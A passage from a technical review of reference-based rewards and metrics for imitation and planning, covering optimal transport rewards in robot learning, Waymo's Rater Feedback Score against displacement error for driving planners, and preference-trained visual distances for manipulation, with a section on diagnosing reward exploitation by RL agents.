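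Pretraining helps only if the agent learns something useful from the first reward. Huey and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into four positions while standing. Agents trained only on TemporalOT averaged just 6.55 successful steps out of a possible 120. Agents trained only on ORCA averaged 62.9, while those pretrained on TemporalOT first averaged 43.3. For holding both arms out to the sides, pretraining reduced the result from 72.7 to 8.5.

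ORCA also assumes that the robot can reach every frame of the demonstration. If a video shows a person in a posture that the robot's joints don't allow, the agent will fail.

### How much matching is necessary

Dong and colleagues tested whether simpler rules would do as well as OT and found that it depended on how the agent learned. They first studied offline learning, where an algorithm learns only from a fixed collection of trajectories, on 23 datasets. The simplest reward they tested used only the distance to the nearest reference state.

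On nine walking and running datasets, a well-tuned learning algorithm did about equally well with every reward. Its total scores were 752 with OT, 759 with TemporalOT and 758 with the nearest-state rule, compared to 796 with the true task reward. On six maze datasets, with a different algorithm, the nearest-state rule scored 404 and OT scored 385.

*Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) reports an even simpler variant, which spreads each state's weight equally over the whole reference. The reward is then the average distance to all the expert's states, with no matching. On one hopping dataset, this scored 80.5, compared with 78.7 for the optimal plan. It did worse on some others, so matching still made performance more consistent.

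The results were very different when a robot arm learned by trial and error. On nine Meta-World tasks, with two demonstrations each, Dong and colleagues found these average success rates:

| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nearest reference state | 0% |
| OT | 44% |
| Nearest state in the matching time segment | 46% |
| The same, smoothed over time | 49% |
| TemporalOT | 50% |

The zero could come from a robot that never moves. Its starting position is part of the demonstration, so its distance to the nearest reference state is always zero. An offline learner is less able to exploit this, because good offline algorithms stay close to the behavior in their data. The segment rule removes the loophole without a transport plan by comparing each moment only with the corresponding part of the demonstration.

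These success rates for OT and TemporalOT are much higher than the results Huey and colleagues report. One measure counts successful episodes and the other also depends on speed, but the timing of the videos probably matters more. The demonstrations here ran at about the agent's pace, which the time mask and the segments rely on. A team that controls its recordings can therefore use a simple rule, but learning from edited or uneven videos requires something like ORCA.

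Order still matters when there are more demonstrations. In the offline tests, the two rules that ignore order performed worse as the number of demonstrations rose from one to 20. With more demonstrations, a state is more likely to be close to an expert state from a different phase of the task.

### Putting the task first

The previous remedies change the distance. Another approach is to give the agent a separate reward for completing the task and let the distance influence only how it does so. Wen and colleagues treat task performance as a constraint. If $v^s$ is the expected imitation reward of policy $\pi$, $v^g$ its expected task reward and $v^{g*}$ the best task reward found so far, the problem is

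$$\max_\pi\; v^s(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^g(\pi) \ge \alpha\, v^{g*}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the agent may give up 10% of the task reward to look more like the demonstration. Training starts with the task reward alone to get a first estimate of $v^{g*}$. The algorithm then gives the task more weight when performance falls below the limit, and imitation more weight when performance is above it.

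They compared this with fixed weights on six tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The humanoid had to cross stairs and stepping stones, but its demonstrations showed people walking on flat ground. When imitation made up half the reward, the agents had the best DTW-based imitation scores, but the humanoid failed on both terrains. A team that selected policies by closeness to the reference would have picked the humanoid policies that failed.

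The constrained agents performed the tasks almost as well as agents that ignored the demonstrations, and imitated better than all the other agents that could do the tasks. In one test of the limit $\alpha$, a robot arm had to reach a point efficiently, but its demonstration took a wavy path. The arm ignored the demonstration with $\alpha = 1$, kept some of its style with $\alpha = 0.9$ and followed it closely with $\alpha = 0.8$.

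On a real four-legged robot, the method reduced mechanical work per run from 1,337 to 1,143 joules. The standard deviations were around 500, so this is weak evidence of a saving. The researchers describe the resulting gait as more natural and agile, but they did not ask people to rate it.

This approach still requires someone to write a task reward, and avoiding that work is one of the main attractions of using a reference. For the humanoid, Wen and colleagues list 17 terms, including penalties for sliding feet, excessive torque and ending an episode by failing. The constraint also can't distinguish good features of a demonstration from bad ones, so it treats a limp that barely reduces task performance the same as a graceful stride.

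*Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* lets users set how much similarity to the demonstration, distance from a person and efficiency each count. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions always count in full. The policy takes the three weights as inputs, and they vary during training so users can change them afterwards.

In simulation, the robot reached its goal without a collision in all 3,300 runs, which covered 33 combinations of weights. When the demonstration received all the adjustable weight, the robot's average Fréchet distance from the demonstrated path was 0.41 m. A simpler algorithm trained on the same rewards succeeded in at most 55% of runs, so adding the weights to the input is not enough by itself.

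The similarity reward in this study came from a trained model rather than a distance. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to a policy that copied the demonstration, and trained the model to score less noisy runs higher. The demonstration was a scripted path around a person, chosen to conflict with the other two goals, and no users rated the results. The study shows that people could reduce imitation if they disliked it, but not which setting they would choose.

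### Signs that an agent is exploiting the reward

A falling distance is what both good learning and exploitation look like, so a team has to check other quantities during training:

- **Success or ratings stay flat while the distance falls.** This is the most direct sign. It requires a measure of success that does not use the distance, or regular comparisons by people.
- **The agent pauses.** A long stretch of the run may match a single frame of the reference. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives an example from simulated traffic, with a reward that was not a distance. An early model responded well to requests for a higher speed score, but 76% of the agents under its control had stalled. The researchers noticed by counting nearly motionless agents and comparing speeds with those in the recordings.
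- **The agent skips steps.** The end of the run matches the reference, but a necessary event never happens. In the bottle task, a check that the stick has left the table would catch this.
- **Episodes get shorter without more successes.** The agent may be ending them to avoid further penalties. If episodes get longer instead, it may be avoiding the goal to collect more rewards.
- **Matches are out of order.** A plot of which reference frame each moment matches should rise from start to finish. Large jumps backwards suggest that the agent earns rewards for the wrong phase of the task.
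- **Rewards are high in unfamiliar states.** When the humanoid in the experiments by Huey and colleagues began to fall, the network that estimated its posture from images predicted that it was still upright, so the reward stayed high. They reduced this error by lowering the reward for images unlike those in the network's training data.

Some of these signs can appear even when the agent isn't exploiting the reward. It may be right to pause when a person is in the way, and a step it skipped may have been unnecessary. Watching a few of the highest-scoring runs is usually a faster way to find out than computing another statistic.

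The Hopper result also suggests a control experiment, in which a team trains one agent with the distance as its reward and another with a constant reward of the same sign and similar size. If the second agent does almost as well, the first agent's success comes mostly from the rules for ending an episode, and it learned very little from the reference.

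## Driving: displacement error, rated trajectories and human judgment

Driving researchers began to distrust displacement error when planners did well on it without seeing the road. As Xu and colleagues recount, Zhai and colleagues in 2023 and Li and colleagues in 2024 found that planners could do this on the nuScenes dataset by extrapolating the car's past motion. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so continuing that motion usually keeps a plan close to the recording. Also in 2023, Dauner and colleagues tested planners on nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with its own simulator. They found that the planners with the best open-loop scores, which measure how closely a plan matches the recording, did not have the best closed-loop scores, which measure how well the planner drives in simulation.

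A planner may make little use of its cameras even when it is trained on difficult scenes. In *MTR-VP*, Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025) trained a planner on Waymo's rare and awkward situations, then gave it blank images. Its ADE over five seconds barely changed, from 3.349 m to 3.351 m. Its Rater Feedback Score (RFS), Waymo's measure based on human ratings, went from 7.343 to 7.341 on a scale from 4 to 10. Waymo's baseline, which uses eight cameras, scored 7.528, less than 0.2 points above the planner with blank images.

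### How people rated the trajectories

RFS replaces the single recorded path with three paths that people have rated. For the critical moment in each scene, a prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then keeps a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. A rater picks three, including at least one good option, and scores each from 0 to 10. Waymo has published the ratings for its 479 validation scenes but keeps those for the 1,505 test scenes hidden.

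Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. They may deduct more if a trajectory has several faults. The best trajectory in every scene scored at least 6, the minimum that Waymo considers safe and feasible.

This rubric partly addresses the complaint by Song and colleagues that the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear, because it can trace that difference to one minor fault. But it adds up very different kinds of faults, and deducts 2 points for a near miss, the same as for unnecessary braking plus a needless lane change. The ratings also come from trained raters who watch from outside, and passengers who like a calm ride may not mind some of the braking for which a trajectory loses a point.

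### From ratings to a score

A new plan gets its score from the rated trajectories near it. Around each of them, at 3 and 5 seconds, is a rectangular tolerance region. A plan inside the region gets the trajectory's full rating, and outside it the score decays quickly. For a trajectory with rating $s$, the score at one of these times is

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

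where $\Delta_{\text{long}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the gaps along and across the direction of travel, and $\tau_{\text{long}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances. The base tolerances are:

| Time | Sideways | Along the path |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The tolerances shrink at low speed. They apply in full if the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s or more, are half as large below 1.4 m/s, and change linearly with speed in between.

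Suppose a rated trajectory starts at 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h. The scale is then

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{6.2 - 1.4}{11 - 1.4} = 0.75$$

so the tolerances at 5 seconds are 1.35 m sideways and 5.4 m along the path. If people gave the trajectory a 10 and a plan ends 1.62 m to its side, then $m = 1.62/1.35 = 1.2$ and the score is $10 \times 0.1^{0.2} = 6.3$. If the plan was inside the tolerance region at 3 seconds, its score there is 10, and the average of the two times is 8.2.

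| Sideways gap at 5 seconds | Score at 5 seconds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1.35 m | 10 |
| 1.50 m | 7.7 |
| 1.62 m | 6.3 |
| 1.75 m | 5.1 |
| 1.89 m or more | 4 |

The last row is the floor. No plan outside the tolerance regions scores less than 4, however far away it is.

RFS handles the earlier case of an obstacle that can be passed on either side, provided raters scored a path on each side. It also doesn't penalize small differences that nobody would mind. But its tolerances are so wide that a plan can still get a 10 when it ends with the car half a metre over the lane line, as happens when a car 1.8 m wide is 1.35 m from the middle of a 3.5 m lane. And because the formula uses only two moments, a plan that swerves at 4 seconds and returns by 5 gets the same score as a smooth one.

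The floor also hides differences between plans. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, every rated trajectory turns left and the planner turns right, which earns a 4. In another, the rated trajectories either stay in the lane or change lanes, and a plan that drives fast between the two also gets a 4. A sensible plan unlike all three rated trajectories would get the same score as one that crashes.

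Published descriptions of RFS differ in two details. Xu and colleagues compute the score for all three trajectories, keep the highest and apply the floor to the final result. In Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for its 2025 challenge, the score uses only the closest trajectory, and the floor applies only outside the tolerance regions. *NTR* (2026), which presents a driving planner, also describes the closest-trajectory rule.

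These details can change a score considerably. A plan that is inside the regions of two trajectories rated 10 and 5, but closer to the one rated 5, gets 10 under one description and 5 under the other. A plan inside the region of a trajectory rated 2 gets either 4 or 2, depending on the description. If it gets 2, moving it outside every rated region would double its score. Anyone who trains on RFS should check which version the code implements.

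### Ratings against simulation

Xu and colleagues compared RFS with simulation results. They made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, departures from the road, progress and similar outcomes. They report that RFS identified the trajectory with the best simulated outcome 82% of the time, compared with 51% for ADE. With three trajectories per scene, random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

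This result supports the ratings much more than the distance rule. People had rated every trajectory in the test, so each was at zero distance from a rated trajectory, and its RFS was essentially its own rating. The tolerances and the decay, which matter for every new plan, had almost no effect on these scores.

Xu and colleagues must have measured ADE from something other than the highest-rated trajectory, presumably the recorded drive. Otherwise the highest-rated trajectory would always have had an ADE of zero, and choosing by ADE would have given the same results as choosing by RFS. The test therefore compares human ratings with closeness to the recording. The ratings did much better, but closeness still did better than guessing.

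Researchers could test the distance rule by asking raters to score new plans with the same rubric and comparing their scores with RFS. Plans near the edge of a tolerance region would be the most informative. If the rule is right, people should rate a plan 1.3 m to the side of a good path about as highly as one 10 cm to the side.

Xu and colleagues also checked that RFS rises with changes that should improve a planner. Training on the difficult scenes, adding cameras and sampling several plans raised one model's score in steps from 7.14 to 7.39. This is reassuring, but ADE might have improved as well.

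### How closely ADE and RFS agree

On the official leaderboard, ADE measures the distance from the highest-rated trajectory, not from the recorded drive, so it shares its most important reference with RFS. The two metrics can still give different results because RFS has tolerances, includes two other trajectories and uses only two points in time.

Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between average displacement error (ADE) and rater feedback score (RFS) across 19 submissions. The planner WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 m, but a lower RFS than most of the others. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many but one of the highest RFS scores.

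The agreement is closer among the ten planners that Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, compare on the test set:

| Planner | RFS | ADE over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 2.682 m |
| DriveMA | 8.075 | 2.662 m |
| RAP (two models combined) | 8.043 | 2.646 m |
| NTR | 7.998 | 2.755 m |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.742 m |
| IRL-VLA | 7.890 | 2.824 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.565 m |
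| DrivoR (reproduction) | 7.783 | 2.956 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.958 m |
| DrivePI | 7.516 | 2.907 m |

The planner with the lower ADE has the higher RFS in 36 of the 45 pairs, and the rank correlation between low ADE and high RFS is 0.83. The researchers chose these published planners for comparison, so they may not be typical of all submissions. ADE is least helpful among the best planners. The three with the highest RFS also have the three lowest ADEs, but among those three, a higher RFS goes with a higher ADE.

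FROST-Drive is the clear exception, with by far the largest ADE but a middling RFS, possibly because many of its errors are along the path, where RFS allows four times as much error as it does sideways. A car 4 m behind the rated trajectory has a large displacement error but may lose no points.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest published RFS, 8.135. Its system adjusts Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

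Differences at the top of the leaderboard are now very small. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for an average over 1,505 scenes is about 0.1 points. Comparing two planners on the same scenes is more precise, but a lead of 0.025 is still weak evidence of which one people would prefer. Teams may also submit up to six times every 30 days, and the best of several scores partly reflects luck.

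### Poutine and AutoVLA

Two planners in the table seem to show the effect of training on each measure. Both refined a language model with reinforcement learning, but AutoVLA's reward was ADE and Poutine's was RFS. Poutine's final RFS was 7.99 and AutoVLA's was 7.56. Xu and colleagues see a larger gain in Poutine and attribute it mainly to the reward.

Poutine had most of its 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA before it trained on RFS. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 7.91 on the test set after learning only to predict recorded trajectories and text. RFS training then added 0.08 points, so about four fifths of the lead must have another cause.

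Several differences between the models could explain this result. Both trained on Waymo's scenes, but Poutine added 83 hours of Japanese driving, while AutoVLA added nuPlan and nuScenes. They also learned from different written explanations and used different prompts. These choices can matter more than the reward. Removing the Japanese data lowered the validation score of Poutine's first version from 8.12 to 7.95, and removing the written explanations lowered it to 7.94. Poutine also has a lower ADE than AutoVLA, although only AutoVLA trained on ADE.

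A fair comparison would train copies of the same starting model on the two rewards and have people compare the resulting plans. Rowe and colleagues ran a narrower test. They trained a model on 416 rated scenes and its RFS rose on 63 others, which shows that RFS is easy to improve. Because they evaluated the model with RFS again rather than new ratings, the result can't show whether it learned to drive better or to make better use of the tolerances.

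Rowe and colleagues also scored the recorded drives, which averaged 8.13 on the validation set, almost the same as Poutine's 8.12 before RFS training. Even a perfect copy of the recording would therefore lose nearly 2 points on average, because raters preferred another path or found fault with every option.

### Threats that the scores miss

FluidTest, the study of added threats by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, gives a very different impression of much the same planner. After the annotators labeled the scenes, AI agents sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, from collision risks to poor lane choice, and people reviewed the results.

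The 151 scenes come from Waymo's validation set. The researchers left out scenes with a very uncertain future, scenes where the recorded car kept a constant speed, and scenes with serious camera errors.

| Planner | ADE over 5 seconds | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

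Ranking the three planners by ADE gives the reverse of ranking them by threats, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The evidence that Poutine adds more threats than RAP is stronger. Poutine added a threat in 34 scenes where RAP did not, and RAP added one in 17 scenes where Poutine did not. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 40. So the study gives good evidence that Poutine's lower ADE did not make it safer than RAP, but weak evidence that a lower ADE generally goes with more threats.

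The Poutine in this study is also a re-implementation, because no official code was available. Its scores match the version of Poutine from before RFS training, so the results don't show whether training on RFS adds or removes threats.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues argue that RFS is no better than ADE as a measure of safety. Even among the tenth of scenes with the highest RFS, 40% contained an added threat. But each tenth holds only about 15 scenes per planner, so this figure is imprecise. The 40% is also lower than any planner's overall rate, which suggests that RFS is somewhat informative about safety.

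RFS also does better than ADE at comparing these planners. On the official test set, the re-implemented Poutine had an RFS of 7.89, VMA 8.06 and the combined version of RAP 8.04. VMA and RAP, which scored clearly higher, also added fewer threats than Poutine. Three planners are too few to establish a pattern, and the threats come from different scenes, but these results do not support treating RFS and ADE as equally uninformative.

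Three examples show how a plan can get a 10 and still add a threat. In one, a cyclist approaches from the left and the recorded car yields, but neither the top-rated trajectory nor the planner does. In another, the recorded car stays still while both the top-rated trajectory and the planner creep into an intersection. In both cases the disagreement is about the ratings, because Waymo's raters and the FluidTest annotators judged the same behavior differently. In the third, the top-rated trajectory turns left properly, but VMA's plan heads towards the edge of the road and still gets full marks. Better ratings would not fix this case, because the fault is in the distance rule.

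The researchers also tested whether different planners fail in the same scenes, as they should if a measure identifies difficult situations. They compared the worst tenth of scenes for Poutine with the worst tenth for RAP. The two sets shared 56% of their scenes when ranked by ADE, but only 25% when ranked by RFS. For added threats, the reported overlap was 73%, which Sun, Zheng and colleagues see as evidence that threat labels are more reliable.

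That comparison is less favorable to threat labels than it looks, because threats were common enough to produce a large overlap by chance. Annotators found them in 80 scenes for Poutine and 63 for RAP, so at least half of RAP's scenes would also be on Poutine's list even with no connection between the planners. The observed overlap of 73% is not far above that. Two random tenths of the scenes would overlap by only about 10%, so an overlap of 56% is far above chance. The advantage of ADE over RFS also depends on the cutoff. With the worst half of the scenes instead of the worst tenth, RFS has the larger overlap, at 70% against 61% for ADE.

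Another limit is who did the labeling. The three project researchers all gave the same answer in 79% of cases, but two of them were at first about as inconsistent as the two outsiders and improved after seeing more examples, which the outsiders did not get. The agreement shows that people can learn to apply the researchers' standard, but not that ordinary drivers share it. The researchers also have an interest in the results because VMA is their own planner, although they include it only as an additional test and it did not come first.

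The question also differs from a preference because it counts the ways a planner is worse than the recorded driver but not the ways it is better. This may explain how Poutine's first version could match the recorded drives in RFS while its re-implementation added threats in most scenes. A planner that improves on half the recordings and does worse on the other half could get a good average rating and a poor threat score. People choosing a car may care about both, but those approving it for the road will probably care more about the threats.

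### Choosing between two driving plans

DriveCritic, the dataset by Song and colleagues, asks directly for a preference between the recorded human path and an alternative. None of the automatic judges that they tested matched the annotator as often as the simple rule of choosing the path closest to the recording:

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Path closest to the recording | 78% |
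| DriveCritic model | 76% |
| Smaller trained classifier | 65% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 55% |
| EPDMS | 41% |

EPDMS is a widely used score that combines rules about collisions, traffic law, lane keeping, progress and comfort. DriveCritic's model is a vision-language model trained to compare plans using camera images and a map. Neither takes the path a human drove as input, so the distance rule uses information that the other two lack. That information is also unavailable to a car on the road, because there is no recording of what a good driver would do next.

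EPDMS did worse than guessing because of how Song and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for scenes where the human driver scored poorly on lane keeping or progress, often because the driver had a good reason to deviate. For example, a driver who leaves the lane to pass a stopped vehicle fails the lane-keeping rule if they stay more than 50 cm from its center for more than two seconds. The dataset helps find such errors, but it does not measure how often EPDMS is wrong in ordinary traffic.

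DriveCritic's training data also depend on the recording. Song and colleagues assumed that the human path was better in 2,626 of the 4,564 training pairs, because the annotator had nearly always preferred it in similar test pairs. GPT-5 labeled the rest. The distance rule would therefore make the same choice as the training label in more than half of the pairs.

The distance rule's accuracy stays well above chance even without the pairs that Sun, Xie and colleagues considered ambiguous. This is evidence that people often prefer what a trained driver did to an artificial alternative.

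People's choices can also be predicted without any recording. Pohl and colleagues tested their safety rules one at a time on their 146 votes. Penalties for collisions and for driving on walkways matched 73% of the votes, counting ties as half. The distance between the end of the path and its target matched 56%, and path length matched 38%. Using all three, with safety first, matched 85%. None of the seven pairs included a choice between a safer path and one that ended nearer the target, so the votes do not show how people would weigh safety against closeness to the target.

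### When the recording shows a mistake

Takeovers of automated cars provide another kind of preference data, because a takeover suggests that the driver disliked what the car was doing or was about to do. The log shows the behavior the driver rejected in the seconds before the takeover, and then the driver's correction, which may have come too late. A planner that copies this log closely learns to correct just as late.

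In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 11,162 takeovers from cars in three Chinese cities. They created alternatives to each recording by moving the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps and by varying the planner's paths. They trained a scoring model to rank these alternatives. For normal driving, the model learned to favor the path with the lowest ADE from the recording. For the six seconds before a takeover, it also learned to score the recorded path lower relative to the others.

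The researchers used the highest-ranked alternatives as new training targets when they scored clearly better than the recording. In simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives, the original planner succeeded 70.9% of the time. Imitating the logs directly raised this to 75.3%, and using the new targets raised it to 81.6%.

Closeness to the recording was thus useful even here, but less so when the driver was unhappy. Takeovers are an imperfect sign of unhappiness, because drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine. Ren and colleagues allow for this by keeping the planner's own paths among the alternatives.

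Errors in the data can cause a similar problem for measures of human-likeness. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated road users by comparing statistics of their behavior with recorded traffic. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse sampled 5,000 training scenes and found an apparent collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories. Nearly all of these are probably labeling errors. A hypothetical driver that copied the recordings but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, far below one that copied the errors too. Although this score compares distributions instead of measuring displacement, it also penalizes any improvement on the reference.

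### A case where reducing displacement helped

Seo and Joa also tested Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator, where they could compare displacement error with closed-loop driving. They varied how strongly the model's written reasoning influenced its path, and trained a small controller to adjust this influence at each step of planning. They rewarded the controller only for reducing a weighted sum of the average and final displacement errors from the recorded drive. They measured this sum in 358 scenes and drove each version once through 300 scenes.

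| Influence of the reasoning | Displacement cost | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 1.05 | 254 | 10 |
| Full (the original model) | 1.17 | 252 | 13 |
| Set by the controller | 0.98 | 262 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning reduced the displacement error by 3%, but the model passed fewer scenes and caused more collisions. The controller reduced the error by 17% and had the best driving results. Differences of about ten passed scenes could be due to chance, but the gap between 7 and 21 collisions is less likely to be.

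The controller could only change how much the model relied on its reasoning, and its training penalized large departures from a setting that already worked well. It therefore had far less room to exploit the distance metric than a policy that learns to drive from scratch. A team that wants to train on displacement can limit its policy in a similar way.

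## Manipulation: learned visual distances and human rankings

A driving score can compare positions on a map. With a robot arm, people often care about a small detail in the camera image, such as whether the gripper holds a cup by its handle or dips its fingers in the water. Expressing such details as positions would require tracking every relevant object, so researchers often use the distance between image features from a visual encoder as the ground distance instead. The score then depends on which details the encoder keeps.

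### General-purpose image features

Many encoders compute features for each cell of an image grid and then average them, so large objects can affect the average more than small ones. Suppose the robot's arm covers 12 of 49 cells and the cup's handle covers one. In one run, the robot grasps the handle as the demonstrator did, but with its arm bent differently. In another, the arm matches the demonstration but the fingers are inside the cup. If each affected cell changes by one unit in the same direction, the average changes by 12/49, or 0.24, for the good grasp and by 1/49, or 0.02, for the bad one, so the bad grasp is 12 times closer to the demonstration by this measure.

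Guzey and colleagues compared encoders on four tasks with their real robot hand. The robot succeeded in 18 of 40 attempts with an encoder trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and in 31 with one trained on demonstrations of the task itself. The second encoder was trained to give similar features to frames close together in time and to predict how the robot had moved between them. The researchers think the ImageNet features failed to capture how the hand and the object were placed relative to each other. The encoder supplied the policy's input as well as the reward, so the reward may account for only part of the difference.

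Image features can also change when the behavior doesn't. When Guzey and colleagues moved the camera 2 cm from where it had recorded the demonstration, the success rate for unstacking bowls fell from nine in ten attempts to six in ten. With shifts of 2 to 10 cm, it fell to two in ten.

### Training the distance on rankings

Training on videos of the task can help an encoder represent the right objects, but it gives no information about which differences people mind. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, get that information from rankings. Their method, representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL), has three steps:

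1. A person ranks three videos of the task from best to worst.
2. Training adjusts the encoder until the best video is closer to the middle one than to the worst one.
3. The robot learns from a reward based on the distance between its own run and a demonstration, measured with the adjusted features.

Both distances are optimal transport (OT) distances. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the best, middle and worst videos, $\phi$ the encoder and $d_\phi$ the OT distance between the encoded videos. RAPL models the probability of the ranking as

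$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{-d_\phi(A,B)}}{e^{-d_\phi(A,B)} + e^{-d_\phi(A,C)}}$$

and looks for the encoder that makes the observed rankings most likely. This is equivalent to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{(A,B,C)} \log\left(1 + e^{\,d_\phi(A,B) - d_\phi(A,C)}\right)$$

Suppose $A$ and $B$ both show a cup grasped by the handle, with the arm in different poses, while $C$ shows fingers in the cup with the arm posed as in $A$. A general encoder might give $d_\phi(A,B) = 0.4$ and $d_\phi(A,C) = 0.3$, for a loss of 0.74. If training changes these distances to 0.2 and 1.2, the loss falls to 0.31. To produce the new distances, the encoder has to give less weight to the arm's pose and more to the fingers.

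For the reward, RAPL matches each run with the nearest of ten expert demonstrations and uses the usual OT reward for each frame. The encoder stays fixed while the robot learns.

### How the rewards ordered good and bad runs

In this first study, a formula rather than people ranked 150 sets of three videos for each encoder. In the simplest simulation, one task was to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. The formula lowered the score by the object's distance to the goal, and by a further 2 points whenever the object was too close to the zone. In the other tasks, the simulated user wanted two objects pushed to the goal together instead of one at a time. The hardest version added blocks of a different shape, which the robot was supposed to leave alone, and irrelevant differences in color.

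Because the raters were simulated, the researchers knew the true reward and could compare each learned reward with it. They also used it to choose videos spread almost evenly from bad to good, which made the problem easier than it would be with real users, whose true reward is unknown.

One of the main alternatives used the same 150 rankings to train a network that predicts a reward directly from an image, with no demonstration to match. The others kept the OT reward and the demonstrations but used encoders trained without rankings. Every policy received the exact positions of the robot and the objects, so only the reward differed.

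When a simulated robot arm had to push two objects together, RAPL led to a success rate of about 70%, similar to training on the true reward. None of the alternatives got much above 10% in the same training time. The results were nearly the same in a harder version with extra blocks, where RAPL led to a success rate of about 65%.

The rewards given to individual videos help explain the gap. One alternative used temporal cycle consistency, which trains an encoder to match frames from the same stage of different demonstrations. Its features mainly capture progress, so it gave high rewards to a robot that approached the goal through the forbidden zone or pushed the objects one at a time. Direct reward prediction did nearly as well as RAPL in the simplest simulation, but with the robot arm it gave a high reward to a run that the simulated user disliked.

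Tian and colleagues also computed how well each reward followed the true reward from moment to moment, averaged over 100 videos:

| Reward | Pushing together | With extra blocks | Different robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| OT, encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, then adapted to the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
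| OT, ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| OT, encoder trained on everyday first-person videos (R3M) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

These rank correlations measure whether a reward rises and falls at the right times within a video. They don't directly measure whether it scores the better of two videos higher, as a test against human preference would. Still, correlations near zero are a strong reason to be wary of using an off-the-shelf encoder with OT.

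Maps of which image regions most influenced the features suggest why RAPL worked. Before training on rankings, the features depended mainly on the robot's gripper. Afterwards, they depended on the objects, the point of contact and the goal. Features learned by predicting reward directly still depended heavily on the arm and the background.

Because the adjusted features depend less on the arm, RAPL also worked when the robot learning the task was different from the one in the ranked videos. In the simple simulation, a longer stick learned to push objects together using an encoder trained on videos of a short stick. The longer stick succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the short one, because it was better suited to the task.

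### Twenty rankings from real people

In the follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used human rankings and a real robot arm. They chose three tasks where a robot can succeed in a way the user dislikes. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by the handle, hold a bag of chips by its edge without crushing the chips, and pick up a fork by the handle before placing it gently in a bowl.

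For each task, the researchers trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that included both liked and disliked ways of doing it. The user then ranked 20 sets of the robot's videos, and RAPL trained an encoder on those rankings. Real-world reinforcement learning would have been difficult, so the researchers instead used the learned distance to generate 200 more rankings automatically. Collecting that many from a person takes about a day per task. They then adjusted the policy to favor the higher-ranked behavior.

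To evaluate each policy, the user judged its behavior as good or bad in 15 different arrangements of the objects:

| Source of the rankings used to adjust the policy | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
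| Direct reward prediction, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| OT with temporal cycle consistency | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| OT with R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

RAPL averaged 0.67, the same as with 100 human rankings. Its advantage over direct prediction from the same 20 rankings is too large to plausibly be chance, but its advantage over direct prediction from 60 rankings is less certain with only 45 trials per method.

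This is the most direct evidence in robot manipulation that a distance can help produce behavior people want, because a person judged the results. The paper refers only to "the end-user", so all the rankings and judgments could come from one person. It also doesn't mention hiding from the user which policy was running. Tian and colleagues evaluated the policies but not the distance, and they don't report how often the distance and the user chose the same video from a new pair.

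### What the reference still contributes

Once rankings have shaped the distance, the demonstrations might seem unnecessary. In the first RAPL study, a reward needed both to work well:

| Information used by the reward | Success at pushing objects together |
|---|---|
| 150 rankings and demonstrations | about 70% |
| 150 rankings, no demonstration to match | at most about 10% |
| Demonstrations, no rankings | at most about 10% |

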